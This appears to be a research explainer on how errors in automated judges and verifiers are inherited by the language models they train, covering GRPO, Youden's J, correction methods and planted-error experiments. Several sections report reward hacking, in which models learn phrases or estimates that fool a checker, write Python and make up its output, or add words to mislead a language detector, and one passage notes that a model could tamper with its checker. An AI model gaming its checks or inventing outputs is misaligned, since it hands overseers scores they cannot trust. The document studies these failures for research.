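# How errors in automated judges are passed on to the models they train

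## What automated judges do in training and how they err

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns first from text and later from verdicts on its own answers. People once chose much of the text and gave many of the verdicts, but other programs now do most of that work. An *automated judge* is any program or model whose verdicts decide what another model, the *trained model*, learns from or is rewarded for. It can be a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key, or a language model larger than the one being trained.

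An automated judge's mistakes can become habits in the model it trains, though some have no effect on the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for a playful style that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The model then began to mention these creatures even in conversations where that reward had never applied.

Developers tolerate these errors mainly because of cost. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the usual case for automatic rewards, which is that they are cheap, need no human annotators, and are widely assumed by developers to be hard to game. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a checker that is always right is often too expensive to run or impossible to build. Developers used to pay people to compare answers, but *Provenance-Grounded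 Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) cites evidence that a language model's preferences can stand in for theirs. Training can also require more verdicts than people could practically give. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used 30,823 prompts with eight answers to each, so one pass through the prompts takes about 247,000 verdicts, and the study covered 41 versions of the training.

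### One model's route through its judges

Automated judges have four roles in training: they filter documents, label documents, supply preferences between answers, and score answers during reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained with judges in all four roles, and its makers published the data and code for each stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, start with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules about length, language and repetition cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates leaves 9.7 billion.

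Next, a classifier called a *quality filter* decides which documents enter the training data and how often they appear. Its developers trained it with explanations written for lay readers and conversations with chatbots as good examples, and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. It therefore scores documents by how closely they resemble the good examples. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. If a good page is removed because of a low score, the model isn't trained on it, and nothing later in training reveals the omission.

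A second classifier sorts Olmo 3's web pages into 24 topics. The developers split each topic into 20 quality bands and sample the resulting 480 buckets in different proportions. The final mix leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software. A page with the wrong topic label therefore appears in the training data the wrong number of times, but the label itself is not included in that data.

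Other developers write the label into the text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2023 method by Korbak and colleagues that marks each segment as good or bad, so that the model learns to predict text given the mark. The method in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning token through every passage that a safety classifier scores as unsafe. The model still reads the passage, but the classifier's verdict changes what the model associates with it. The labeller may itself be a language model. For *Gaperon* (2025), an English-French model family, Llama 3.1 was prompted to grade web pages low, medium or high on criteria including accuracy, clarity and grammar.

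After pretraining, Olmo 3 learns to answer by imitating worked answers, most of which come from other language models. For one large set of programming problems, Ettinger and colleagues took up to 16 solutions per problem from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. When the tests give a wrong verdict, a faulty program enters the training data or a correct one is left out.

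The next kind of judge is an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to grade answers. Its preferences, scores or criticisms are called *AI feedback* when developers use them as a training signal. To train the chat version of Olmo 3, developers had GPT-4.1 grade several models' answers to the same prompt. They then paired a preferred answer with the worst one and trained Olmo 3 to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the worst.

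The useful signal in such a pair is the contrast between the two answers. On pairs for the reasoning version of the model, imitating only the preferred answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while learning from the contrast raised it to 72.9. These pairs were ranked by the size of the models that wrote the answers, not by a judge, but the result implies that a judge that ranks a pair the wrong way round teaches the model the opposite of what the developer wanted.

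GPT-4.1 also tends to prefer longer answers, and Ettinger and colleagues report that models often learn this bias along with the intended signal. They therefore limited the difference in length within chat pairs to 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept using the judge despite its bias, probably because adding its pairs to those ranked by model size raised the chat model's average score from 57.6 to 60.4.

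The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a judge scores them. These scores affect what training reinforces. Most of Olmo 3's scores come from a *verifier*, a judge that checks an answer against a reference. In mathematics, a program compares the final result with the answer key and returns 1 or 0. In programming, it runs tests. General chat makes up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the reasoning model. No program can check these answers, so another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores them between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. Other developers use a *reward model* here, which is trained on comparisons between answers to score any answer.

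### Eight answers to one question

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The trained model makes several attempts, the judge scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scored attempts more probable in future. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method and the basis of Olmo 3's, takes a group of answers to one question and measures each score against the group's average. In the version for Olmo 3, the *advantage* of answer $i$ in a group of eight is

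$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8),$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. A positive advantage raises the probability of that answer, token by token, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose the question is "What is 31.25 minus 30.75?" and the answer key lists 0.5. The checker reads only decimal numbers and, to allow for rounding, accepts anything within 5% of the key. The model writes eight answers. The *true reward* is the score an answer would get from a judge that made no mistakes.

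| Final answer | True reward | Advantage it should get | Checker's reward | Advantage it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (two answers) | 1 | +0.625 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 1/2 | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 0.51 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.625 |
| 0.6, 1.5, 5 and −0.5 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |

Two of the eight verdicts are wrong, but the average reward is 0.375 with or without these errors, so a developer who watches only the average would miss them. The update makes "1/2" less likely and "0.51" more likely. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns +0.625 and −0.375 into about +1.29 and −0.77. Ettinger and colleagues omit this division because it gives too much weight to questions on which nearly all the answers get the same score.

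Because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, the model learns nothing from a question when every answer gets the same score. If all eight answers had read "1/2", all eight would have earned 0 and every advantage would have been 0. For the same reason, a feature that every answer shares gets no net reinforcement. A phrase becomes more common only if the answers that contain it score better than the others in the group. It then spreads whether or not it affected the score, because the advantage applies to the whole answer.

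A judge can also give partial credit. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an LLM judge grades each of the eight answers from 1 to 5 against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The researchers convert each grade to a reward between 0 and 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75. The calculation across the group stays the same.

### Kinds of error

The rejected "1/2" is a *false negative*, a good answer or document that the judge rejects. The accepted "0.51" is a *false positive*, a bad one that it accepts. Papers on safety classifiers often use these terms the other way round, because there a "positive" is a page that the classifier flags as harmful. For example, the audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists safety data sheets and source code among a classifier's typical false positives. These are harmless pages wrongly flagged, so they are false negatives in the sense used here.

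Both terms depend on a choice about what the judge should reward. If only the final answer counts, a correct answer reached through muddled reasoning deserves its reward. If the reasoning counts too, rewarding that answer is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi observe. Errors can also come from outside the judge itself. The answer key can be wrong, the software that extracts the final answer can pick up the wrong string, and a model with enough access can tamper with the checker. For some of Olmo 3's programming problems, language models wrote both the solution and the tests. The developers kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests it failed. If the solution failed a test because the solution was wrong, this procedure removed a correct test.

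Errors can also be random or systematic. A *random error* depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a grading server that lost one verdict in ten and recorded each lost verdict as a rejection would produce random errors. A *systematic error* depends on some property of the question or answer, as when a checker rejects every fraction. Egashira and colleagues, who make this distinction, note that the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training, whereas the rate of systematic errors can change, because the model may learn to avoid or produce the property that triggers them. A model that loses reward for fractions can switch to decimals, and the false negatives then disappear without anyone fixing the checker.

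The opposite case is the *exploitable error*, a systematic false positive that the trained model can learn to trigger. Examples include a judge that accepts any answer containing a certain word, and the checker with the 5% tolerance if the model finds rough estimates easier than exact sums. The result is usually called *reward hacking*, in which the judge's score rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model, because training can reinforce only what the model sometimes writes. For example, a judge that approves anything in Latin does no harm to a model that never produces Latin.

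A *blind spot* is a kind of question, answer or document on which a judge errs consistently. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with a judge that rejected most of the correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A model in training does not choose its questions, so it cannot seek out or avoid this kind of blind spot, but it can learn to respond differently when it gets such a question.

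### Inheriting, washing out and compounding

Suppose a judge's error favours some behaviour, such as refusing to answer, on one kind of question. Let $b$ be the share of new questions of that kind on which the trained model shows the behaviour, $b_0$ the share for a model trained the same way but with correct verdicts, and $e$ the judge's error rate on answers to the same questions. The trained model has *inherited* the error if $b$ is higher than $b_0$ at the end of training. The error has *washed out* if it affected the model during training but $b$ has returned to $b_0$ by the end. It has *compounded* if $b - b_0$ is larger than $e$, meaning that the error is larger in the trained model than in the judge.

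Suppose a judge rejects 40% of correct answers about rivers, and a model trained with correct verdicts refuses 5% of questions about rivers. If a model trained with the faulty judge refuses 30%, it has inherited part of the error. If it refuses 90%, the error has grown in training, and if it refuses 5%, the error has not affected its refusal rate.

The questions have to be new, because a model can memorise a wrong answer that earned a reward and repeat it only for that question. Yue and Vance found that single wrong verdicts mostly have this effect. The point at which training stops also matters. Random errors tend to slow learning, so a model may catch up if training continues but be left weaker under a fixed training budget. Obtaining $b_0$ is hard because it requires a judge that is always right, which is why Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems that a program can check exactly.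 For matters of style, there is often no such judge and no common scale for comparing $b - b_0$ with $e$.

Errors can also compound by passing to later models. Developers reuse one model's answers as training examples for the next, so the second model can learn to imitate habits that a faulty reward gave the first. OpenAI found that creature words had entered a later model's examples this way. This can happen between developers too. Olmo 3 imitates some answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO and automatic verifiers. A mistake in one of those verifiers could therefore show up in Olmo 3, even if the Allen Institute's own judges never made it.

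## What theory predicts about errors in a reward

Algebra settles part of the question of which errors a model inherits. Take a judge that accepts or rejects each answer and makes only random errors. It accepts right answers at a rate $a$ and wrong ones at a rate $f$, the *false-positive rate*. If the true reward $r^*$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the judge's average reward is

$$E[r \mid r^*] = f + (a - f)\,r^* = f + J r^*.$$

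The difference $J = a - f$ is *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average. If a share $c$ of the group's answers is right, the expected average is $f + Jc$, and the expected advantage of answer $i$ is

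$$E[A_i] = (f + J r_i^*) - (f + Jc) = J\,(r_i^* - c).$$

The false-positive rate cancels because it raises every answer's expected reward by the same amount. With a perfect judge the advantage would be $r_i^* - c$, so the only effect of random errors on each expected advantage is to multiply it by J.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If four of a group's eight answers are right, the expected average reward is also 0.6. Right answers then have an expected advantage of +0.3 and wrong ones −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect judge, so the model learns the same thing more slowly.

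A single update can still go the wrong way. When all eight answers are right, this judge rejects at least one of them in 57% of groups, and the update then makes a right answer less likely. These mistaken updates average out over many groups, but they add noise to training.

Errors also change the standard deviation by which the original GRPO divides. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the combined effect. By its formula, the judge above shrinks the signal to 61% of its proper size on a question that the model gets right half the time, and to 28% on one that it gets right 5% of the time. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on hard questions.

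### When J is above, at or below zero

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the share $p$ of wrong answers to one question as training goes on. In their simplest case it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. Everything to the right of the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, accuracy only drifts at random, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning and not where it ends, which the paper calls "rate, not fate". By its estimate, a judge with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

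Even a perfect judge can't help if $p$ is exactly 1, since the model then writes no right answers to reinforce.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used software tests to grade its solutions and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

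| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly complete for a judge only slightly worse than a coin toss. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as 0, lowering J further.

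The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of $\sigma$. On a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for the judge that rejects too much and 0.44 for the one that accepts too much. The equation therefore predicts that learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with the stricter judge. Late in training, learning can become slower with the stricter judge, because it still rejects some right answers when nearly all answers are right. This keeps the rewards noisy, and the last wrong answers disappear more slowly.

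These runs lasted 1,410 steps and ended at different accuracies, so they support the claim about direction but can't show that all judges with a positive J lead to the same accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation closes the gap in accuracy. It trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with flipped verdicts and varied the number of answers per question. The gap persisted even with much more computation. This is evidence against reading the theory to mean that a developer can always make up for a poor judge with more computation. It is weaker evidence against the equation itself, since more answers per question reduce the noise in each update but do not make training longer.

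### What a drift penalty changes

Reinforcement learning often penalizes the trained model for drifting from the starting model, but Rad and colleagues ran their tests without this penalty. The penalty usually grows with the *KL divergence* between the two models, a standard measure of how much their probabilities differ. With this penalty, even random errors can lower the final accuracy.

In the simplest version, without division by the standard deviation, training settles where the penalty balances the reward. The odds of a right answer are then the starting odds times $e^{J/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training with a perfect judge ($J = 1$) multiplies the odds by 36, which raises accuracy from 20% to 90%. With a $J$ of 0.6, the factor is $36^{0.6}$, or about 8.6, and accuracy levels off at 68%.

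El Mansouri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GRPO. With a fixed penalty and a positive J, the model ends up better than it started but strictly worse than it would with correct verdicts. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion and also show that the penalty keeps the model at its starting accuracy when J is zero, and that the model gets worse but does not collapse completely when J is negative.

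### A phrase that always passes

Now give the judge one exploitable error. It accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, and at the start of training the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers and in no right ones. The average false-positive rate hardly moves:

$$0.99 \times 30\% + 0.01 \times 100\% = 30.7\%.$$

J falls from 0.6 to 0.593, a change that most audits would miss. But a wrong answer that includes the phrase now always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.9 on average, so a model gets the highest reward by giving wrong answers that include the phrase.

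Rad and colleagues describe an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by an exponential of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The table shows the results of this update, with a step size of 0.1, for a question that the model at first gets right half the time.

| Updates | Right | Wrong, with the phrase | Wrong, without it | Judge's average reward | J |
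|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 90 | 97% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 93% | 6.9% | under 0.1% | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 460 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 700 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

For the first 90 updates, accuracy and the judge's average reward both rise. Ordinary wrong answers quickly become rarer because the judge usually rejects them. The phrase gains on right answers much more slowly because its reward advantage is only 0.1. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero and then falls, while the judge's average reward keeps rising.

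The judge stays the same throughout training, but its J changes because the wrong answers change, until nearly all of them contain the phrase. The rule about the sign of J therefore still holds at each moment, as Rad and colleagues note it should, but a J measured before training does not predict how training ends.

The example simplifies in two ways. Under the plain gradient update, the takeover is much slower because the model has to write a rare answer before training can reinforce it. And if right answers can also contain the phrase, it spreads through them too, until all answers earn a reward of 1 and learning stops at whatever accuracy the model has reached. Egashira and colleagues observed both a collapse and a plateau when they planted the trigger words "python" and "Certainly".

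A drift penalty helps here. With the same penalty as in the earlier example and a model that starts at 20% accuracy, the phrase rises from 0.8% to 3.8% of all answers and stops there. Accuracy ends at 66%, against 68% without the phrase. The penalty limits the harm from this exploitable error, but it also makes the accuracy lost to random errors permanent, so a developer has to know which kind of error the judge makes before deciding how strong the penalty should be.

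### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked the large one's score, which served as the true reward. For reinforcement learning, the score followed

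$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The true reward climbs at first, peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and then declines. When the researchers instead had the model write many answers and kept the one with the best score, the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

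In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for methods that learn directly from preferences, with no separate reward model, so the pattern is not limited to one training method. But fitting the curve requires a trusted measure of the true reward, which developers usually lack. An average score also does not show which behaviour the judge wrongly rewards.

Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the highest accuracy reachable with an imperfect verifier depends on how many right answers the verifier can accept while accepting almost no wrong ones. Early tests that use little computation cannot predict that maximum.

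### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, simple arithmetic can undo random errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The *backward correction* replaces the judge's reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{J}.$$

For the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an accepted answer now earns 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5. Right answers average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 and wrong ones average 0, the same as with a perfect judge.

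The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, here 10%. It gives accepted answers a weight of +0.1 and rejected ones −0.9. The average weight is zero for right answers and 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and the probability they lose shifts to right ones. This is useful because a developer can often find false negatives by rechecking rejected answers.

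The amount of error to correct varies greatly between judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker on a set of mathematics problems rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. An LLM judge on the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the backward correction has no effect in the original GRPO, because it only shifts and stretches all the rewards, which changes nothing after dividing by the standard deviation. They therefore estimate what the standard deviation would be without the judge's errors and divide by that instead. In the version of GRPO without the division, the correction only divides each advantage by J, which gives the reward more weight against the drift penalty but does not change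 which answers training favours.

The experiments first measured the error rates of existing reward models on about 1,500 school mathematics problems, with half of the correct solutions made wrong by changing numbers. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. With the correction, a small Llama model trained on that reward model's verdicts reached 59.2% accuracy, up from 52.5%. On programming problems, where another reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, two small models gained 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points.

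The smaller gains may be due to chance. By the researchers' own algebra, correcting the reward alone should have no effect in the original GRPO, yet in one comparison accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with that correction. They read the drop as evidence that the second step is necessary, but since the two runs should have been equivalent, a difference of three or four points can apparently arise by chance.

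The backward correction assumes that J is positive, that the developer knows the rates, and that errors occur at random among right answers and among wrong answers. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all questions. Their altered solutions may also be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, which would make the measured J too high. The correction also does nothing about the phrase, since a wrong answer that contains it now earns 1.17, while a right answer averages 1.

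### Correcting AI feedback with human labels

Systematic errors need a correction that depends on the answer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many comparisons from an LLM judge with a smaller number from people. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences between pairs of answers. Olmo 3's developers used DPO for its chat version. Training lowers the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model fits the preferences.

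The method first computes the loss on the pairs that the LLM judge labelled. Next, the judge labels the pairs that people have already compared, so each of these has two labels. The difference between the loss with the judge's labels and the loss with the human ones is an estimate of the judge's bias, and the method subtracts it:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}} - \left(L_{\text{AI on human pairs}} - L_{\text{human}}\right).$$

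Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people do so in 55%. Pairs labelled by both the judge and people show this 15-point gap, and the subtraction removes its effect on average. Simply adding the human-labelled pairs to the training data would not do this, because the AI labels would still far outnumber them.

The human-labelled answers may come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely its two answers are under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers than under the model that wrote the pair. If each answer is twice as likely, the pair counts four times. In tests on film-review sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the corrected training came close to the results of training on human labels alone.

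The correction requires human labels that reflect what the developer wants, and human-labelled pairs that cover every kind of answer in the AI-labelled data. Its DPO version also assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each answer has a hidden score and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. People's preferences do not always fit this model, and Xia and colleagues give a second method that does not rely on it.

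Coverage is the harder condition to meet for rare errors. If a phrase appears in 0.5% of answers, 500 human-labelled pairs contain it about five times, which is too few to estimate a bias well. The phrase could still become common later in training.

### Traits that spread because they accompany reward

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026, with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of an unwanted trait.

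Population genetics offers a simple account of traits that merely accompany reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the *Price equation*, which ties the change in a trait to its covariance with success. For a small step of the idealised update used for the phrase, it reads

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(x, r),$$

where $T$ is the share of answers with the trait, $\eta$ is the step size, $x$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and $r$ is the judge's reward. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait earn more than average, whatever the reason.

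Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 30% of the right ones but only 10% of the wrong ones begin with a heading. With a perfect judge, the covariance between headings and reward is 0.05, so training makes headings more common even though every verdict is correct. A judge with a J of 0.6 and only random errors lowers the covariance to 0.03. If that judge also accepts answers with headings 5 percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong, the covariance rises to 0.038. The link between headings and right answers accounts for 0.03 of this, and the judge's bias accounts for the other 0.008.

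The spread of a trait during training does not prove that the judge favours it. Headings, for example, would become more common even if the judge's verdicts were correct, and only the increase beyond that would count as inherited from the judge.

*Trait Hitchhiking* first tests the equation in a small simulation where the reward depends only on quality. Traits correlated with quality become more common, traits correlated with poor answers become less common, and the equation closely matches both trends.

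The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model. Beam's developers used how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much of an advantage the reward gave it, to predict how it would change during training. These two measures together predicted the changes better than the starting frequency alone. The developers also fitted an equation to a single run and used it to predict the gains in reward in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They then changed the rewards and added filters to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

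## Experiments that plant known errors in the judge

Researchers can study one kind of error at a time by taking a judge that is almost always right, such as a set of software tests, and changing some of its verdicts on purpose. They train a model on the altered verdicts, then grade it with the unaltered judge. Comparing it with a second model trained without the planted error shows how much damage the error did.

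### Random flips

The simplest planted error reverses verdicts at random. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversing 40% of the rewards while training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% under correct rewards. The altered judge has a J of 0.2, and Rad and colleagues predict that a small positive J slows learning without reversing it. When Lv and colleagues reversed half the rewards, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

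Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, did much worse in the same study. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. Llama may simply be fragile in reinforcement learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained it on short Python problems, and its score fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 even though the verdicts were correct.

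Plesner and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3 8B. Each Python problem has three tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The model wrote a group of 16 programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of the groups. Late in training, the model scored 0.890 with correct results. It stayed within one point of that score with up to 20% of groups reversed, then lost 2 points at 30% and 8 points at 40%. At 50% it averaged 0.355, below the 0.487 it had scored before training. Results varied enough between runs that the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

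Reversing whole groups does little harm because it preserves the contrast between answers. When every reward $r$ in a group becomes $1 - r$, each advantage changes sign but keeps its size. The expected advantage is therefore

$$E[A_i'] = (1-p)\,A_i - p\,A_i = (1 - 2p)\,A_i,$$

which points the right way as long as $p$ is below one half. If all 16 programs are right, a reversal gives every one of them 0, and the model does not change at all.

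Reversing verdicts on single programs or single tests did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate. At 10%, it lowered the best scores of Qwen3 8B and a second model, GLM4 9B, by 3 to 5 points, while reversing whole groups lowered them by less than 1. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The way advantages are calculated may explain the gap. When every program in a group is right, wrongly rejecting one trains the model to be less likely to produce it, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the mistake. In a group of 16, the rejected program gets an advantage of about −3.9, while each of the others gets only +0.26.

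Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so the smaller one probably harmed training by accepting wrong ones. The experiment can't show which wrong programs mattered, because the researchers didn't choose the judges' errors.

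### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues chose the errors themselves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 sums four times each. No sum appeared twice, so the models could not gain by memorising answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training with each planted error.

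| What the judge gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that set out a formula on its own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
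| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up with accuracy close to that of the model trained on correct verdicts. In a *plateau*, accuracy rises and then levels off too low. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, often to nearly zero.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. The largest gap came when the judge rejected half of Olmo's right answers, which left the model 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. This fits the prediction that rejecting too many answers slows the last part of learning, when most answers are right. But Qwen doesn't show the same pattern, since it did slightly better with random rejections than with random acceptances.

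Systematic false negatives also delayed learning without stopping it, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. When the judge rejected formulas on their own line, the models stopped formatting them that way and then learned as usual. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues used a judge that rejected every right answer in English, which at first meant nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and Olmo learned to add repetitive English words that misled the program used to detect the language. Accuracy recovered in both cases, so an audit of accuracy alone would miss what the models had inherited from the judge, such as Qwen's habit of answering English questions in Chinese.

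Changing style doesn't help if a judge rejects every right answer in some subject, because the model then learns nothing from questions about it.

The judge that accepted near misses caused learning to plateau. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to estimate. Almost all answers then received a reward of 1, and learning stopped because the rewards barely differed. Widening the tolerance from 10% to 100% of the right answer lowered scores by only another 2 to 4 points, since learning would have stalled anyway.

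Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted answers by allowing only errors above the right answer or only errors below it. The judge made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the trained models ended up less accurate, especially Olmo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer who compared the two judges by error rate before training would have picked the worse one.

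### "Certainly" and "python"

Both trigger words follow the same rule and are easy to write, but their effects are very different. Each model learned a whole way of answering that usually goes with its trigger word. A model rewarded for "Certainly" starts its answer with that word and then solves the sum, usually correctly. A model rewarded for "python" writes a short Python program and makes up the output, because it cannot run the program. In one example, it gave an output of −33.05 for a sum whose answer is 79.64.

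Qwen trained with the "Certainly" error could still solve most of the sums, but less reliably. Given 16 attempts per sum, it solved 90% of them at least once, almost the same as the 91% for the model trained on correct verdicts. After training with the "python" error, Qwen solved only 4% in 16 attempts.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*,

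$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would get from a perfect judge. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the other answers to the same question. The researchers measured it for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. They then trained 51 copies of Olmo, each with a judge that accepted any answer containing one chosen phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

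| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompany good answers spread along with them and cause a plateau, even if they start out fairly rare. Phrases that accompany bad answers cause a collapse if they are common at the start. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Rarer phrases of this kind tend to disappear before they do any harm.

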